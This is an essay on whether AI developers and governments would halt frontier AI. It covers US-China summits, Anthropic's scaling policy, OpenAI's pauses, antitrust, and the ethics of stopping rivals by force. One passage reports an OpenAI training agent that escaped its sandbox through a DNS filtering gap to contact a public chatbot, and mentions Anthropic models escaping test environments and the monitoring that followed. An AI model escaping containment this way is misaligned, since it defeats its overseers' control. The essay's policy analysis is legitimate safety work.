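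Other differences make a deal harder. Everybody knew what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima, but governments still disagree about whether AI could escape control. Inspectors can look for data centres, as they can for uranium mines and enrichment plants, but algorithms are easier to copy and improve in secret than anything in the nuclear case. The American lead in AI is also much shorter than the four-year American lead in atomic weapons, and negotiations over the Baruch Plan took six months to reach a first vote. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy.

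### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. The written commitments come from the first, in Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments published. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

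The two texts on AI are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term for AI in general, so it doesn't mean that the two governments agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability. Neither text provides for inspections or limits what either country may build. An incident channel could still be useful during a halt, because a government that detected a strange cyberattack could ask whether it was an accident before assuming it was deliberate.

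Trump and Xi also differed in public. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. This public evidence suggests that the country in the lead is the one that doubts the danger, which is the harder case in the game above. But Xi gave up nothing by making his remark, and it doesn't show that China would accept limits on its own developers.

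Most of what is known about the second summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, comes from officials' accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

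A rule about military decisions would not slow AI development, even if both countries kept to it. The United States had also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei's policy combines such limits with talks on safety, but a Chinese official who already suspected that a halt would lock in the American lead would probably have taken the tighter limits as confirmation. By early December, neither government had publicly offered the other a halt, so China's response to such an offer is still untested.

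## Whether a leader would stop when the time came

No government has offered to halt, so the best evidence on whether a leader would stop comes from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for when they would hold back. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone if necessary, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, each time for two weeks or less.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

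Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would need. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment until they were. Anthropic called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

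Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as unconditional.

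Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. The company now commits to a few measures whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them alone. These include security strong enough to keep a state from stealing a model, which matters to any leader that hopes to keep its lead during a pause. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing.

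Anthropic mainly argues that a lone pause can make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model's risks were low or high, which made the public case for action weak. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place.

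The argument against pausing alone is strongest for a company that is level with its rivals or behind them. A company that is well ahead has some time before a rival takes the lead, and Anthropic still promises to delay in that situation.

### What the current policy requires of a leader

Anthropic makes a conditional promise to delay in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. The promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, the company promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

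In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic has promised to burn its lead but not to drop out of the race. If the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts, the company can resume development with alignment still unsolved. Based on the figures for late 2026, the delay would last two or three months at most.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged, though without certainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not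 meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the research was heading.

Whether Anthropic's promise to delay applies will most likely depend on the evidence about its competitors. Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its rivals haven't released, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to judge. If it is unsure, the promise doesn't require a delay. OpenAI and Google were so close behind in late 2026 that Anthropic could reasonably conclude it wasn't bound to delay.

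The appendix also covers the case where every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic would then match their safeguards, delaying if necessary until it had done so. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In mid-2026 it also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same, without committing to it. Companies still have no agreed way to verify one another's pauses.

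### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, says the old version gave staff a reason to misjudge their own models. If they declared that a model had passed a high threshold, the company might have had to stop, so they were under heavy pressure to find that it hadn't.

Karnofsky also thinks such rules work only when their goals are within reach. The policy got many teams to cooperate on blocking requests for help with biological weapons, which was hard but possible. Protecting models from the best state hackers was so far out of reach that the goal didn't help anyone plan. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. A company on course to win is also more credible when it proposes a joint halt. He thinks pausing alone might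 be right in some future situation, but that nobody can define that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this as a question of trust. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without matching Anthropic's transparency. They also think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas few people will react to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly address this criticism.

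Williams and Freund criticized the change but came to accept the new policy, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they prefer honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. Karnofsky, who defends the change, also doesn't expect any leading company to slow down much because of a policy like this. All three therefore think the old promise probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic.

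Karnofsky's point about misjudgement also applies to what is left of the promise. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable and whether the company's lead is significant, and it would have to delay if it answered yes to both.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on one of its own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model with "Critical" capabilities while the company is still developing it, even if there is no plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had this capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that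 didn't meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The pause included the largest such run it had planned, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the July attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as the two main reasons.

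The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an agent training on an information-gathering task tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later.

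OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services. The company abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment work, because the agent had broken out even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's controls since the pause. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

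The pauses show that a leading company can stop important training at short notice, and will do so for an incident less serious than the one in July. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the disadvantage can't have been very large, because Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index in October.

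The two pauses are weak evidence about whether a developer would sustain a long halt. They lasted about 25 days in total, and in both cases the company knew which controls to repair. A developer that can't solve alignment wouldn't know what to repair or when it could restart. OpenAI also resumed in October once it had better containment, though it hadn't shown that its next models would no longer try to escape.

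Anthropic's record is similar. The same newspaper reports that it froze some training environments and paused non-essential training after several of its models escaped from test environments over the summer. In November it postponed its next release because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for a more capable model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that the company limited its own staff's use of a model while it improved monitoring, and may extend the delay beyond January. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and its restriction of Mythos in April is a public example. But all of these delays were far less drastic than Clymer's self-destruction option.

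### Money, staff and the antitrust suit

A long halt would be much more expensive. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly.

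Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47 percent over the previous quarter. At that rate, it would take in about $195 billion over a year, compared with $68 billion if revenue stayed flat, so a halt that kept revenue flat for the year would cost about $127 billion in sales. That estimate is probably too high because growth was already slowing sharply, but a company that stopped alone might also lose existing customers to rivals with better models.

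These pressures mainly affect a company that stops alone. If every developer stopped, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models without rivals releasing better ones, and could use chips meant for training to serve more customers. Some investors would still lose money, because they had paid for growth that depended on new models.

Staff can push a company to stop or to keep going. Many own shares that would lose value in a halt. But Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A company with such staff might find it harder to abandon a promise to stop, if the staff can see what its models do. Anthropic's policy requires it to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and protects those who report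 violations.

Competition law is another difficulty. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

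American law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, but agreeing with rivals to do so is much riskier. The suit therefore threatens a joint stop, which would hurt each company least. Even if the suit fails, it gives lawyers a reason to discourage executives from telling one another what they would do. A law requiring every company to stop would mostly remove the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal.

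### What could bind a leader in advance

| Constraint | What it requires | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to delay when ahead | A delay while the company has a significant lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic's board, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic's approval rule | Approval by the board and the trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks rivals pose anyway | The same board, after consulting the trust |
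| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model | OpenAI's leaders, who can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, with oversight from a board committee |
| Existing rules such as California's | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks | Legislators and regulators |
| The federal law Amodei proposes | A wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and official power to block training | Congress, which has not passed it |

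A company can rewrite a voluntary policy that is meant to restrain it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July. It described some changes as clarifications, and one change strengthened the trust's role in outside reviews. But in July it also decided that a model would not count as highly capable if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That makes the promise to delay somewhat less likely to apply.

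Existing laws give these policies some legal weight, but mostly by requiring companies to publish them. Anthropic also meets its legal obligations through a separate document, so enforcing that document wouldn't necessarily enforce the promise to delay. Securities law may help a little more, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. That makes a false statement about its models riskier in a prospectus than in a blog post.

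A law could also require a company to stop unless it could show that continuing was safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But as long as OpenAI judges its own documents, it can approve a weak one when it is in a hurry. A regulator with the power to reject the documents would make the requirement much stronger.

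Ownership terms that would commit a company to stopping are less developed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh its mission against profit but doesn't require them to stop development for the mission's sake. Shareholders could agree to stronger terms before a crisis, for example by giving trustees who own no shares the sole right to restart training after a halt. Chip contracts could let the company resell capacity it no longer needed, which would make a halt less expensive. Williams and Freund suggest smaller steps, such as minimum spending on safety goals and board approval for every model above a certain capability.

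To show that a rule binds it, a company would have to accept a disadvantage because of the rule. The Astra case is modest evidence that OpenAI's rules did bind it. OpenAI said publicly that the model might have passed the threshold, even though this obliged it to slow down, so Karnofsky's worry about misjudgement didn't come true there. But eleven days later the company announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, and outsiders would need to compare the old and new versions to see whether the next such model would face the same delay.

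A board or trust refusing to let its company continue would be stronger evidence that a leader would stop, as would a delay that lasted until a rival had caught up. Outside evaluators would have to confirm that the company had stopped and had applied its thresholds honestly. Nobody has yet reported a case like that at a leading AI company.

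## Who has the right to stop others

A leader hardly needs anyone's permission to stop its own work. But stopping alone gains it only months, so any plan for a longer halt also has to stop other developers, some of whom will not have agreed. How strong a justification the leader needs depends on what it does to those developers and on whose authority it acts.

### Who acts, and what they do

| | A company | One state | A coalition of states | A body open to all states |
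|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops its own work | Its own decision | Needs ordinary legislation | Needs its members' agreement | Needs its members' agreement |
| Refuses to supply others | Its own decision, within competition law | Export controls | Joint export controls, which leave fewer other suppliers | A general embargo |
| Coerces others, for example with sanctions | Has no authority to | Common but often disputed | Harder to dismiss as one country's interest | Within the UN Security Council's powers |
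| Uses force | A crime | Lawful in self-defence | Lawful in self-defence | Lawful if the Security Council authorises it |

Measures further down the table need stronger justification. A rival has no general right to the leader's chips, so refusing to sell them deprives it of little it was entitled to. Sanctions can harm people who have nothing to do with AI, and an attack on a data centre can kill them.

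A company also needs a stronger justification for stopping others than a government does, and a single government needs a stronger one than a broad coalition. A company answers to its owners and a government to its citizens, but neither answers to the foreigners it would be stopping. Critch's objections to a company planning a pivotal act are partly about this. A coalition of many governments can still be wrong, but its actions are less likely to serve only one member.

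Cyber sabotage falls between coercion and force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber operations would probably not count as a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence, though other rules of international law would still limit what it could do. Many argue that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was a use of force, but no state has said so.

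### The argument for coercion

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligence imposes a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Others may prevent someone from imposing such a risk, if their means are necessary and proportionate.
3. So others may stop the builder by such means.

The argument for a right to stop others is a version of the argument for self-defence. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) lists four conditions for justified self-defence that philosophers generally accept: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it.

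Experts disagree about how grave the risk is. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. They also point out that the nuclear industry and other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be grave.

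Builders can't easily claim that everyone has consented. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation, which a patient can refuse, but nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence. People might consent through their governments, but no government can accept a risk of death on behalf of foreigners.

A builder can also say that others will build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues attribute roughly this reasoning to Elon Musk. If every builder could use this excuse, none of them would be responsible for a danger they were creating together. The excuse is stronger if the builder is safer than whoever would take its place, which is roughly Anthropic's reason for staying in the race. Such a builder may be reducing the total risk, so it is less clear that others have the right to stop it.

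### What an attack would achieve

The proportionality requirement hardly limits what a defender may do when the threat is extinction. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Someone who compared only these numbers could justify a major war over a 1 percent risk of extinction.

The harm an attack might cause should be weighed against only the part of the risk it would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombing a rival's data centres lowers the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 percent, because the rival can rebuild and other projects continue. That prevents 80 million expected deaths. If the attack also has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, it causes 100 million expected deaths, so it does more harm than good. Rendall and colleagues note that eliminating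 a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and a state can't call an attack necessary if it wouldn't work.

Attacks on data centres can also harm civilians. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banking operators in the United Arab Emirates had outages, and that a 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data centre took down more than 3.6 million web pages. A site used only to train AI would have fewer outside users, but companies can use the same chips for training and serving customers.

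### Pre-emption and prevention

The ethics of war usually allows a state to pre-empt an imminent attack, but not to start a preventive war over a danger that may come later. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2012) defines preventive force as military action in anticipation of harmful actions that are neither occurring nor imminent. Human rights law makes a similar distinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, notes that exceptions to the right to life typically cover lethal force against an imminent threat. A government's duty to protect people from its own AI companies therefore doesn't give it a right to bomb AI companies in other countries.

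By this definition, an attack on a training run would nearly always be preventive, because training usually harms nobody by itself and the system it produces might turn out to be weak or safe.

Supporters of force can reply that waiting makes sense only if the defender can still act later. An army can fight an invader on the day it crosses the border, but governments can't recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI long before a catastrophe. On this view, a state should use its last chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm is years away.

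This is a strong reply, but frightened governments often believe they are at their last chance. If each could attack for that reason, all would have more to fear from one another, and wars would become more likely. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to keep it from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It then found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons, as The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recounts. AI projects would be at least as hard to judge from outside, because satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its owners are training.

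Article XII of the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to justify attacks on AI projects under the law of self-defence. It declares that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens every party, and cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. A party could act on credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

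The draft calls such attacks pre-emptive, but it requires only the development to be imminent, not the harm. Countries can agree to that standard among themselves, and a member that broke the treaty would have accepted the consequences in advance. But the draft also allows attacks on countries that never signed, and other countries can't waive those countries' rights for them.

### When the leader is the judge

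If the danger of superintelligence entitles anyone to stop a developer, it usually entitles others to stop the leading developer first, because that developer is closest to building it. A leader that keeps racing while it attacks its rivals can't claim that force is necessary, since it hasn't tried stopping and offering them the same terms. If it uses an only partly aligned AI to perform a pivotal act, it also imposes the kind of risk it claims to be preventing.

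If the leader stopped first, that would remove the inconsistency, but it would still have an interest in the outcome. It would decide how dangerous the rival's project was and whether talks had failed, and an attack would also protect its lead.

Some advice to the American government already mixes safety with rivalry. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that officials rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project to work out when one would make sense and what form it could take. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the report as suggesting military strikes. CNAS also advises the government to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The argument that AGI imposes risks nobody consented to can't justify copying or stealing the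 technology, because it applies just as much to an American project.

*The Preventive Use of Force* would allow preventive war only under a system of rules that holds both those who propose force and those who reject it accountable. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty has a weaker check, since the treaty's executive council would review each attack only afterwards. The United States and China would run that council, so they would be reviewing any attacks they made themselves.

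### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes the most general argument for creating an authority that can stop others. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

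The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

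Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of this table applies them to AI.

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | A version with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Small groups can build a dangerous system with a few chips |
| Powerful actors have reasons to cause or risk it | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Companies or states race although they know the danger |
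| Many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | Many organisations each hand a little more control to AI |
| Nobody recognises the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Developers all believe a system is safe, and are wrong |

Bostrom argues that dealing with most of these dangers would require both preventive policing strong enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. In his most extreme illustration of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. If this cost $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output.

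The AI race in 2026 is closest to the second row, in which powerful actors knowingly take the risk. Watching citizens does little to stop them, and Bostrom thinks it could worsen conflicts between states. His argument therefore mainly supports stronger global governance of AI. Extreme policing would become relevant if better algorithms let small groups build dangerous systems, which could happen during a long halt.

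Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should adopt either remedy. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace. But he thinks both remedies would take years to establish, possibly longer than the world would have after the first clear warning. He considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused, though this would make later abuse easier.

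Bostrom adds that, in theory, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution in an emergency. He is describing what could prevent a catastrophe, not who has the right to do it, though a leader might take this as permission for a pivotal act.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection weakens the case for watching everyone, but it matters less in an AI race, which could end in catastrophe even if nobody wants one.

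In the same essay, Bostrom questions the assumption that technology will keep developing. He thinks stopping all development would be unrealistic and itself catastrophic, but he favours holding back especially dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A ban on superintelligence fits that advice, but enforcing it worldwide would require much of the global governance that critics such as Hanson distrust.

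### Concentrated power and ways to limit it

One of Carlsmith's main worries is that enforcing restraint could concentrate power dangerously. He is less worried about regulation within a country. The American aviation regulator, for example, approves planes without building any, and several companies still compete to build them. Between countries there is no neutral regulator, so whoever approves new AI may also end up controlling it. He is especially wary of plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military supremacy and then enforces the rules.

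Unrestrained development could also concentrate power. The first company or government to build superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the catastrophic risks of racing. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could make authoritarian rule easier in some ways, but they think the present course is riskier. Carlsmith adds that slower development could give societies time to preserve their checks and balances, but he doesn't try to settle which effect is larger.

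These points support a halt by treaty more than one imposed by a single dominant country. A treaty may concentrate less power than a race would, because several countries can still check one another. A halt imposed by one country lacks this advantage, because that country must first gain the supremacy that people fear from a race.

The most important safeguard may be to keep the regulator that approves AI systems separate from the projects that build them, so that nobody who takes over the regulator also gets control of a superintelligence.

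Time limits can keep emergency powers from becoming permanent. But if the whole halt ended on a fixed date, the race would restart whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Governments could instead apply time limits only to the most dangerous powers. The right to attack foreign data centres might expire every two years unless members renewed it, while restrictions on training stayed in force until members voted to lift them.

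Transparency works only if outsiders can check the evidence. The American government presented its case against Iraq in public before the invasion, and the case was still wrong. Giving independent inspectors access is therefore a better safeguard than publishing a statement.

Governments can also share control. The vetoes in MIRI's draft would make it harder for the United States or China to turn the treaty against the other. But the remaining 191 members of the United Nations would have much less say. Scher and colleagues prefer a small executive council because it can respond quickly, and they would let it admit more countries. A larger council would be slower but have a better claim to represent the people it restrained.

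### The search for a public mandate

Clear public support would make it harder to dismiss a halt as the project of a few companies or governments. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the institute's polling, in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is a reason for Congress to restrain American companies, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, and their support gives the United States no authority over China.

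In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach existing systems. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress. Congress had passed neither ban by early December. If it passed either one, it would have a much better claim to restrain American developers than any rival company has.

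The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has the broadest international constituency but cannot impose rules. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments would have to create the authority to impose such rules, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions to enforce them.

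The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security requires little of its signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even stricter terms would not let the call authorise a halt on all the leading developers.

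Company support for regulation also makes some people suspicious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in rules that would bind its competitors. But the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also bind Anthropic, and it wouldn't burden a small company that wasn't building a frontier model. Expensive tests would deserve more suspicion, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new rival. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, the danger could still be real, but Congress would have a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the law.
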